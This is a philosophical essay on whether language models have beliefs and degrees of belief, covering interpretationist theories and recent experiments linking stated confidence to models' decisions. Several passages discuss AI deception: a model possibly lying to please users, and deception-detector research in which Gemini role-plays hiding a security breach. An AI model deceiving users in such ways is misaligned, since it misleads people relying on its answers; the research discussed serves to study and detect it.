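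An instrument that only reports, such as a barometer, is a little like the monk in that neither will ever place a bet. But the monk already has the credence that would guide him if he began to want tea, whereas nothing would count as the barometer's beginning to want something. The café owner who adds a motor and a cost dial has built a larger device, and she decides how the motor responds to the pointer. She could make it treat the "30%" position as a chance of 30% or of 90%, and nothing in the barometer makes either more correct.

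Elliott's view also takes into account what a state does in a typical, well-functioning member of its kind. In people, the states that represent mountains help to determine which way they walk and what they bet on, whereas the position of a barometer's pointer determines nothing else in the barometer. The pointer does guide action when people read it and then take umbrellas, but the person weighs the rain against the nuisance of an umbrella, and the credence that explains taking it is the person's.

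### Credence without preference

Konek offers a different way to accommodate the monk, which he calls epistemic interpretivism. It keeps the idea that credences are whatever best makes sense of a person, but they have to make sense of the person's comparative beliefs rather than their preferences. An example of a comparative belief is being more confident that the mountain is Everest than that it is K2.

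Konek's example is Grandma, who predicts the weather from a feeling in her bones and the behaviour of the cows. She thinks rain is more likely than not this evening. A weather app gives a chance of rain above 50%, and anyone who accepted that number would agree with her. The app's numbers therefore make sense of her opinions, and would even if nobody had made the app. On Konek's view, a person's credences are the numbers that most strongly support their comparative beliefs. If several sets of numbers do this equally well, the person's credences are the set that comes closest to being rational.

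These numbers are often far from unique. If Grandma's only opinion about rain is that it is more likely than not, any credence above 0.5 and below 1 fits. Konek accepts this, since someone with so few opinions gives us no reason to choose 0.6 rather than 0.9. More comparisons narrow the range. If she also thinks rain is more likely than rolling four or less with a fair die, but less likely than rolling five or less, her credence lies between about 0.67 and 0.83.

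Konek holds that there can be an estimate without anyone doing the estimating. Thermometers provide estimates of temperature, a tree's rings provide an estimate of its age, and tea leaves provide a very bad estimate of how much good luck is coming. He thinks a number is an estimate if someone judges it by how close it comes to the true value. The percentages on the barometer's dial are therefore estimates, and fairly good ones, but they would be the barometer's credences only if it had comparative beliefs that the numbers could be used to make sense of. Konek explains how to get from comparative beliefs to credences. But he treats comparative beliefs as attitudes in their own right and gives no test for finding them in a machine, which leaves open who or what has them.

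### Incoherent believers

People's credences often break the laws of probability. Someone may be 70% confident that a train will be late and 50% confident that it won't be. An interpreter who starts by assuming that everyone is rational will find it hard to ascribe such credences. Ramsey allowed for them, since he argued that people who have them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. But his method of measuring credences applies only to people whose preferences obey his rules, and it always assigns those people coherent credences. Meacham and Weisberg add that if having credences meant fitting such a representation, advising anyone to be coherent would be pointless, because everyone with credences would already be coherent.

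Konek's view does better here because it puts fit before rationality. In a coin version of his example, someone is no more confident in heads than in the contradiction "heads and not heads", and no more confident in tails than in that contradiction, but is more confident in "heads or tails". No probabilities agree with all of these comparisons. Konek therefore looks for numbers that do agree with them and are as close as possible to being probabilities, measuring closeness by squared differences. This gives credences of 1/3 in heads, 1/3 in tails, 1/3 in the contradiction, and 1 in "heads or tails". The 1/3 credence in a contradiction is odd because the person's comparisons are odd. A different measure of closeness might give different numbers.

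Interpreters who work from preferences can relax the assumption too. Elliott doesn't expect anyone to follow a decision theory exactly, and looks for the internal states that come close enough. He also allows theories that add factors such as attitudes to risk. Adding factors makes the interpretation more realistic but gives the interpreter more to adjust. A woman who turns down a bet may doubt that she would win, care little about the prize, or dislike gambling.

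Ascribing different desires can hide incoherence in the same way. Suppose the café owner also buys a sprinkler for her plants, with its own dial for the chance of a dry day. It runs when that chance, multiplied by the cost of the damage a dry day would do to the plants, exceeds the cost of the water. One morning the awning's dial shows a 70% chance of rain and the sprinkler's shows a 50% chance of a dry day. An interpreter who accepts the costs she entered will ascribe incoherent credences to the system. An interpreter who insists on coherence can say that the system is only 30% confident of a dry day and cares about the plants five thirds as much as her figures indicate, since $0.5 \times 1 = 0.3 \times 5/3$. Both interpretations predict when the sprinkler will run, but only the first would lead her to check the dials.

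## Arguments over ascribing beliefs to language models

An engineer could describe everything the café owner's awning and sprinkler do in a few sentences. Nobody can do that for a language model, which makes it harder to say how far one counts as a believer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Some of the trouble arises simply because people use "language model" for a bare next-token predictor, for a chat assistant with such a predictor at its core, and for an agent that uses tools to carry out long tasks.

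### From text predictor to agent

Dennett's enriched thermostat had several ways to detect cold and several ways to deal with it. Its states led to one another, and it would have been suitable for few other jobs. These features allow a rough comparison of the three kinds of language model.

A bare predictor does poorly on the first two because it only turns text into token probabilities, but it does better on the third. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example of Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. In another test, the researchers chose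 one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model played those games as well as the others, so it had not just memorized games.

The bare predictor's main weakness as a candidate for beliefs about the world is that an interpreter can take all of its states to be about text. Given the first half of a flat-earth pamphlet or an astronomy textbook, it will continue in the same vein. An interpreter who ascribes to it only beliefs about how texts continue will predict both continuations correctly, while one who ascribes to it the belief that the earth is round will be wrong about the pamphlet.

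A chat assistant is harder to reinterpret in this way, because its developers have trained it further to give helpful replies. It will say that the earth is round however the user phrases the question, and it will usually point out the error in a pamphlet that a user asks it to check. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if people gave such replies, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed that their replies were cooperative, and he asks whether the same is true of language models. One reason for doubt is that an assistant can act only by producing text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason why a person who could act only in text should lack beliefs.

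Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's invoices show the wrong dates. The agent might conclude from the user's description, a failed test or the code itself that one function is at fault. This conclusion might lead it to rewrite the function, look for other programs that use it, or warn the user that old invoices are wrong too. These cases share no single stimulus or response, so the belief that the function is at fault unifies them, as Bennett required.

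| | Bare predictor | Chat assistant | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes of input | Text | Text and often images | Also files, search results and test results |
| Range of action | Probabilities for the next token | Answers, questions, refusals | Also edits, searches and running programs |
| States that lead to other states | Many, inside the network | Also through written reasoning | Also through plans that it revises |
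| Resistance to reinterpretation | Low, since everything can be about text | Moderate | High, at least for the task in hand |

All three are far more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy did not think complexity alone gave a car beliefs. The bare predictor may have beliefs only about text. The agent is the most likely of the three to have beliefs about anything else.

### A convenient shorthand

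The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks people should be careful about ascribing beliefs to language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he accepts remarks such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park", which he considers harmless because nobody takes them literally. But he worries that language models are so fluent that people will forget that talk of their beliefs is shorthand.

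In Shanahan's example, Alice asks a simple question-answering program called BOT which country is south of Rwanda, and it correctly answers Burundi. Alice may casually remark that BOT knew this, but Shanahan denies that it "really" did. He is asking whether people would still want to use the word "knew" once they had learned more about how the system works, not claiming that there is a hidden metaphysical fact about what BOT knows.

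He argues that the bare model inside BOT only models which words are likely to follow which others, and that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. He compares this to the nursery rhyme in which "little star" follows "Twinkle twinkle", where there is no fact to know apart from the words. He accepts that it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but argues that BOT cannot use "true" and "false" as people do, because it cannot check its words against the world or argue them out with people.

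The first part fits the flat-earth example well. The second applies to a simple chatbot of 2022, but Shanahan thinks the concept of belief becomes more applicable when developers give a model tools, cameras or a robot body. A coding agent that says it has fixed a fault, runs a test, and withdraws the claim when the test fails is checking its words against something other than words. It still takes very little part in the shared human life that Shanahan considers the background to talk of truth.

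Dennett would reject the contrast between a useful shorthand and real belief. Shanahan explains "really" in terms of what people would want to say after learning more, which depends partly on whether the better-informed description is useful to them. This brings him closer to Dennett's position than his examples suggest.

### New names

Those who deny that language models have beliefs need another explanation of what the models do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the view, which they call bibliotechnism, that the models are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries or photocopiers. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him only because the original page did, so no one needs to ascribe beliefs to the photocopier.

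Language models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can get their meaning from human writing too. They imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data. The resulting sentence, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is false and may be new, but its words and grammatical form come from people.

It is harder to explain how a language model could refer to someone by a newly invented name. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have copied the reference.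 On a standard theory, anyone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone, so the case is easy to explain if the model has intentions.

The intentions that make a model's words refer to things may belong to people rather than to the model. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that no one has thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the thermometer's makers intended its numbers to work that way. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds an identical one just to measure the probability of sentences. They think it would be odd if the name "Marion Starlight" referred to someone only when the first team's model produced it.

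Lederman and Mahowald argue against another suggestion, that readers supply the meaning of a model's words. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn the next day's weather from the croak, but it would not mean what the word means. The frog is much like the barometer with percentages on its dial. People can learn from a reliable signal even when it doesn't express anything its producer thinks.

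Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who takes interpretationism seriously. They have some sympathy with the opposite reply, that "Marion Starlight" refers to no one. They also emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have such states and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent. The argument does little to support credences, though, because an intention to call Robespierre by a new name doesn't have to come with any degree of confidence.

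### Representations, actions and credences

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy existing theories of the mind, and they treat representing the world and being disposed to act as separate requirements. Different philosophers have held that a representation must carry information, influence what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, share a structure with what it represents, or arise through selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

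The first condition, carrying information, is the easiest to meet. The philosopher Dennis Stampe used the barometer as an example. A fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, so the reading represents the storm although neither causes the other. Carrying information therefore does not distinguish a language model from the instrument in the calibrated-instrument objection. The other conditions are better at distinguishing them, since no state inside a barometer takes part in reasoning.

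Goldstein and Levinstein think the more serious doubts concern action. They regard coding agents as striking new evidence, because these agents break a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it and try again when something fails. But the agents get their goals from the user's instructions and start each session with no memory of the last. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has also argued that training gives models only shallow tendencies, which vary with the wording of a prompt.

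The first two points should not much trouble a follower of Dennett. A thermostat's goal comes from whoever sets the dial, and a person who forgets everything overnight still has beliefs during the day. An agent that saves notes to a file can also keep some of what it learned. The third point matters more because it concerns prediction. If a trivial change in a question leads a model to behave quite differently, ascribing stable beliefs to it is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

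Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so the agent that plays chess in one session may have no interest in the poetry that another writes. Or a single model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers may be lies. The second reply makes credences harder to measure, because the more often a model's words differ from what it believes, the weaker the evidence its stated confidence provides. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

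In their 2024 paper on confidence, Keeling and Street reach a similar verdict about credences. They think researchers who attribute credences to language models mean the same kind of state that people have, which helps cause behaviour. They set aside models' self-reports because training makes models mimic human language. They find it more promising to argue that credences best explain some ability. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It may do this by using degrees of confidence about where things are, or by exploiting statistical patterns in language.

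Keeling and Street don't think evidence from probes settles whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief. A probe can often predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, but this would also be possible if the model had desires about those sentences and the strength of the desires happened to correlate with the truth. Even a state that resembled belief might not come in degrees. Keeling and Street conclude that credences are a plausible but unproven explanation of what models can do.

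Capable agents have strengthened the case for ascribing beliefs to language models more than the case for ascribing credences. An agent could find and repair the fault in the invoices with all-or-nothing beliefs, much as an observer can predict a chess computer without ascribing degrees of confidence to it. The case for credences would be stronger if, on the same evidence, an agent ran further tests before changing a bank's payment system but not before changing a hobby website. That would resemble the effect of the cost dial on the awning.

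### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. As Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?*, a system quasi-believes something if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing" it under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Chalmers leaves open whether the system also believes it. Searle could therefore accept that a chatbot quasi-believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, while insisting that it believes nothing. Dennett would count any such quasi-belief as a belief.

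Someone who claims only that language models have quasi-credences, to use Chalmers's term, need not dispute the calibrated-instrument objection to real credences. But the objection also applies to quasi-credences, since a barometer is no better a candidate for those, so the evidence that a language model has them must still come from something other than calibration. The term is useful because people who disagree about real belief can at least agree on what to look for.

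Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that terms like "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" cover too much. They would let one say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about the person it was talking to. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like one of degree. He also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief.

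Whether ELIZA qualifies depends on the scheme of interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers and its ease of use. They argue that treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies is more accurate and covers more than ascribing beliefs to it, since the table also predicts the program's mistakes. A scheme that ascribes beliefs only when doing so improves on such simpler descriptions will exclude ELIZA, as Dennett's excludes the lectern. Congdon's second point still holds for anyone who rejects interpretationism, because the new term only postpones that question.

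### Whose belief is it?

Berger and Dung cite a study in which a language model, asked to talk about something that made it anxious, wrote that the thought of public speaking made its palms sweat, even though it has no palms. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of such output as role play. If someone prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, we can describe the character it plays as a liar without ascribing any beliefs or intentions to the model, just as we can say what Hamlet believes without saying that the actor believes it. Unlike an actor, the model has no views of its own behind the part, so it is "role play all the way down". Berger and Dung add that Shanahan later suggested some chatbots may be best interpreted as having beliefs and intentions.

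Role play makes it hard to say what a model believes, even for researchers who take no side in the philosophical debate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that calling a statement a lie requires knowing what the speaker believes. Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another.

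To test this assumption, Smith and colleagues began conversations by telling Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They then found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, though strong evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen appears to have changed its belief about its own identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

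Another prompt cast the model as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and professional calm, then assured him that every document was safe. When the researchers told Gemini after prompts of this kind that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. An interpreter can explain this as pretence without changing the other beliefs they ascribe to the model. Qwen's case is different because the belief that best predicts what the model will say about itself has changed with the context.

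One possible response is to ascribe the beliefs to something other than the model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that they plausibly belong to the character that emerges as a user and a model interact. They begin with a case in which ascribing beliefs to characters would be wrong. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will say from what she believes and wants. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's ideas about the Queen and her wish to keep the game going, and this also works when someone steps out of character. Roberta's and Callum's minds are enough to explain everything that happens, so there is no need to ascribe further minds to the Queen and Cadenza.

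Keeling and Street deny that a language model is like Roberta. If it were, the assistant that users talk to would have no more beliefs than the Queen. They cite evidence that, outside conversations, models trained as chatbots behave much like bare predictors and produce output that makes no sense in psychological terms. They conclude that the design or physical stance suits the model itself, so there is no second mind whose beliefs could explain what the assistant says in place of the assistant's own.

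The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the character is an illusion in the user's mind. Successive replies may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, connected only by the text of the conversation. Keeling and Street compare his view with the film *Cast Away*, in which the stranded Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him and both tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its supposed beliefs, they would have no reason to agree, since the ball does nothing of its own accord. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can find out by making the request. The changes of data centre need not matter either. In *The Princess Bride*, several men take turns as the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues because each of them behaves as Roberts would.

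Keeling and Street present this as a plausible consequence of interpretationism, but they don't argue that interpretationism is true. Their test also excludes some characters. The secret service agent seems to relate to the assistant as the Queen does to Roberta, because the assistant's understanding of the game explains both the performance and what happens when it stops. Telling Gemini that it is Qwen, by contrast, affects the assistant itself. Because the test compares explanations, the assistant could also end up in the Queen's position if someone found a better way to predict conversations by ascribing beliefs to the underlying model.

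Chalmers takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation and its memory, so he too identifies it with neither the abstract model nor the hardware. An experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) indicates how much the thread can matter. Smolin and Wilder gave two models the record of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. They had each model reason five separate times about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. They then continued each piece of reasoning several times and asked for a probability.

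Continuations of the same reasoning gave more similar probabilities than continuations of different reasoning. Across this task and two others, the starting reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in answers to a given case. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another. This suggests that different conversations with the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but that a conversation can also develop beliefs of its own.

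This makes a record of calibration harder to interpret. Researchers usually put each question to a model in a fresh conversation. If credences belong to conversations, 500 answers are single forecasts from 500 believers, and the record measures the calibration of the group. Suppose 500 strangers each answer one question and say they are 80% sure. If half of them are generally right 65% of the time when they say this, and the other half 95% of the time, the group will be well calibrated, although nobody in it is.

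## Experiments on whether inferred credences predict what models do

Dennett denied that a lectern has beliefs because ascribing them to it doesn't improve anyone's predictions. To apply the same standard to a language model, we have to choose a simpler description and measure how much better we predict the model's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it. Computer scientists have worked out how to do this for goals, and several experiments from 2026 come close to doing it for credences.

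### Measuring predictive gain

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best serves that goal. Each description assigns a probability to what the system did, and the researchers use Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent.

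In the most general version of the method, a description that takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves that weight. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule for switching on the heat takes about as long to state as the goal of keeping the room near the set temperature. The two descriptions differ far more in length for the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, takes a few words to state.

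They tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The device description was a table of how the triangle moves, given its last move and what is in front of it. The agent description had it heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Converted into bits, their results for five paths were:

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Gain from the agent description |
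|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 | −28 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | +10 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 121 | 104 | +17 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 | −37 |
| Moves at random | 204 | 208 | −4 |

If the two descriptions start out equally probable, a gain of 10 bits makes the agent description roughly a thousand times as probable as the device description. The wall-follower is a less clear case than its score suggests. One could describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but the experiment allowed only the four balloons as goals and so didn't test that description.

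A more basic difficulty is that, if there is no penalty for computing time, a device description can include a program that works out the best action for any goal, so it never needs to be more than a fixed number of bits longer than the agent description, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow calculations as well as long descriptions. Dennett's Martians, who predict stockbrokers by following every particle, would do badly under such a penalty.

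The same method can measure predictive gain for beliefs. If $a_i$ is the system's $i$-th actual choice, and $\ell$ is the length of a description in bits, the gain over $n$ choices is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{belief}}(a_i)}{P_{\text{rule}}(a_i)} - \left(\ell_{\text{belief}} - \ell_{\text{rule}}\right)$$

Suppose that a description in terms of beliefs and the best mechanical rule both give every actual choice a probability of 0.9. The ratio of the probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the belief description gains nothing, as with a thermostat. If the rule gives each choice only 0.6, the belief description gains $\log_2(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.58 bits per choice. Any extra length is subtracted from the total gain. If the belief description is 40 bits longer than the rule, its net gain first becomes positive at the 69th choice and is about 18 bits after 100.

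*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but compares the goal description with random choice rather than with the best mechanical rule. In its example, a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its moves better than a coin toss by 0.28 bits per move. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

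A thermostat that always switches correctly would also get the maximum score. The measure shows whether behaviour looks aimed at something, but not whether a simpler rule would predict it equally well. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so the barometer scores zero for goals about the weather, which its pointer does not affect. MacDermott and colleagues warn against applying the measure to a language model's output text, because any system that behaves predictably gets the top score if goals can concern its own outputs.

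Both measures test for goals and largely assume what the system knows, as when the triangle is assumed to know the maze. An experimenter can instead test for credences by stating the stakes and inferring the credence from the choices. The same credence must predict many different choices, because an interpreter who could pick a new number for each choice could fit any set of choices. The mechanical alternative should also have access to all the information the interpreter uses.

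Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, include beliefs explicitly but don't compare predictions. They check whether the changes in a machine's state are consistent with it having beliefs about things it cannot observe and acting optimally on them. The result is yes or no, and a very simple machine could pass even if describing it in terms of beliefs didn't help anyone predict its behavior.

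### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ran the most direct test so far. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects, each case with one unknown that had two possible answers. In the medical cases, the model read a profile of a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, the unknown was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, the model read the materials of a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether the average response would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

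The researchers put 16 questions to each model about every case, each in its own prompt. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale and as a choice between ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions with stated stakes, at four levels and in three wordings. At one level, the three wordings were:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
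- accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.

Anyone who maximizes expected points, or minimizes expected cost, should say yes to all three when their credence is above 20%. The stakes work like the cost dial on the improved thermostat.

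Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind each model's answers about a case there is a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the latent belief. For a yes-or-no question $j$, their formula is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Each question has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which stay the same for all cases. Together they set the belief at which the model switches from no to yes and how sharply it switches. If the switch comes at 20% and $\beta_j$ is 3, the chance of a yes is 8% when $z$ is 0.1 and 83% when $z$ is 0.3. Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. The stated probability fixes the scale, because its formula treats it as $z$ plus some noise.

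They fitted these values for each model and subject on most of the cases and tested them on the remaining fifth. For each test case, they used some of the model's answers to infer which values of $z$ were likely, then predicted its other answers. In the main test, they predicted all 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, and then predicted those three answers from the decisions.

This worked well for the most capable models. When a model had responded differently to two cases, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The method worked much less well for smaller models, whose chance of saying yes rose only weakly and noisily with the latent belief. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold.

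In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder applied the formula to kinds of questions they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to two of the three wordings and predicted the third, did the same with the three subjects, or held out a wording and a subject together. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for the others.

They also checked how well they could predict with a single question. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, measured as ranking accuracy above chance. For example, if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranked 87% correctly, with chance at 50%, the share would be 37/40, or about 93%. The share was lower for weak models, whose latent beliefs also predicted their actions less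 well.

A model can rank cases correctly without applying the stated stakes correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes at degrees of belief close to the ones the instructions required, but Google's small Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B did not. Models also often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another wording, as a person who dislikes gambling would. Smolin and Wilder conclude that the weaker models can still have degrees of belief, though these may not work as probabilities.

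How much of this is predictive gain depends on which rival descriptions the latent belief is compared with, and Smolin and Wilder tested few. Their measures of accuracy compare it with guessing or with always predicting the average response. They also tried using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one, and replacing the formula with a more flexible curve. Neither predicted noticeably better, which is good evidence that one number is enough. But the rivals are all versions of the same idea, and none is a mechanical rule that predicts the action directly from the case.

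Such a rule would be easy to try on the kidney patients, whose profiles have only about a dozen entries. "Say yes if the patient is over 60 or has high blood pressure" might predict a model's screening decisions quite well. A fair comparison would also let the rule use any of the model's answers that the interpreter has seen, because the interpreter has to infer the latent belief afresh for each case and can't predict anything from it until the model has answered some questions. Without this comparison, we know that the belief description predicts well, but not whether it predicts better than a simple rule.

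The café owner's awning would do perfectly on a test like this one, because anyone who knows the reading on its dial and the costs she has entered can predict every movement of the motor. But its gain would be zero, since the mechanical rule is just as short and accurate.

The transfer between subjects is the best indirect evidence that a capable model differs from the awning. A rule about age and blood pressure doesn't apply to werewolves, so an interpreter who relied on such rules would need a new set for each subject. The belief description needs only the stated stakes and a number for each case, which gives it the kind of unity that Bennett asked for. The longest mechanical description, a complete copy of the model, would predict better still, but at 16 bits per parameter, a copy of even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma would take 64 billion bits.

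The researchers asked the models to reason before answering, so a model may have written "about 30%", compared this with the stated threshold and chosen accordingly, like the people in Frankish's account who reason from explicit premises. That would explain the results without assuming that the model had a credence before it wrote anything, though an interpretationist could still say that the model acted on a credence.

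### Whether stated confidence guides choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested stated probabilities without assuming anything about a model's preferences. They gave four models descriptions of patients in four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and persistent crying in children. In one prompt, the model stated the probability that the patient had a given condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

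If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient, also knowing its choice should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose that a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of illness and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 18 of those 40 turn out to be ill, but only 12 of the other 60, then its choices draw on information that the 30% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found some such leakage in all 16 combinations of model and setting. Using the model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout.

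They also tested whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, the evidence was weaker in six, and they did not in one, Llama on children with fever. Passing both tests shows only that the model behaves like a roughly rational agent who believes the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues say that this is closer to failing to refute the claim that the model believes it than to proving that claim.

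Unlike these two studies, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compares credence with a simpler explanation of the models' choices, in this case whether to answer a question. The researchers asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the token probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence in the first round, adjusted for calibration, was 77%.

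Confidence was a far better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, how easy it was to retrieve relevant information about it, or its subject and wording. Based on the published figures for GPT-4o, predicting its 1,000 choices from confidence takes 86 fewer bits than predicting them from difficulty, with formulas of the same length. The gain is real but small, at less than 0.09 bits per choice.

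A sceptic could offer another mechanical explanation. When a model spreads its token probability evenly over four answers, a fifth option needs less probability to be the most probable, so the model will abstain more often whether or not it has a credence. This would explain much of the result, but not why stated confidence, which the researchers had asked for separately before offering the option to abstain, helped to predict abstention even after they controlled for the token probabilities.

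In a further test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%, and otherwise to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing adviser. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence strongly affected whether it asked for advice, much as both the dial and the damage costs affect the awning. The wording of the instructions also mattered a good deal. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B asked for advice on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most requests for advice at a threshold of 100%. An interpreter who had tried only the original wording would have concluded that Gemma's confidence hardly guided its choices.

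Other studies found a weaker link. Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction that their own stated probabilities favour. Smolin and Wilder cite this work as evidence that models' statements and actions are inconsistent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could answer a question or abstain, and the prompt specified a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly failed to use it well when deciding whether to abstain.

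This is compatible with the latent belief's success in predicting choices. A model that answered whenever its credence exceeded 40%, when the penalty called for 80%, would be easy to predict but would still lose points. We also could not tell from its choices whether it ignored its credence or cared less about the penalty than it was told to, which is the familiar problem of separating credence from desire. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models behaved this way, ranking cases to some extent but switching in the wrong places.

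*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later answer or abstain than of whether its answer was right. This held for four models that answer immediately and four that reason first. Token probabilities, by contrast, predicted abstention about as well as they predicted correctness.

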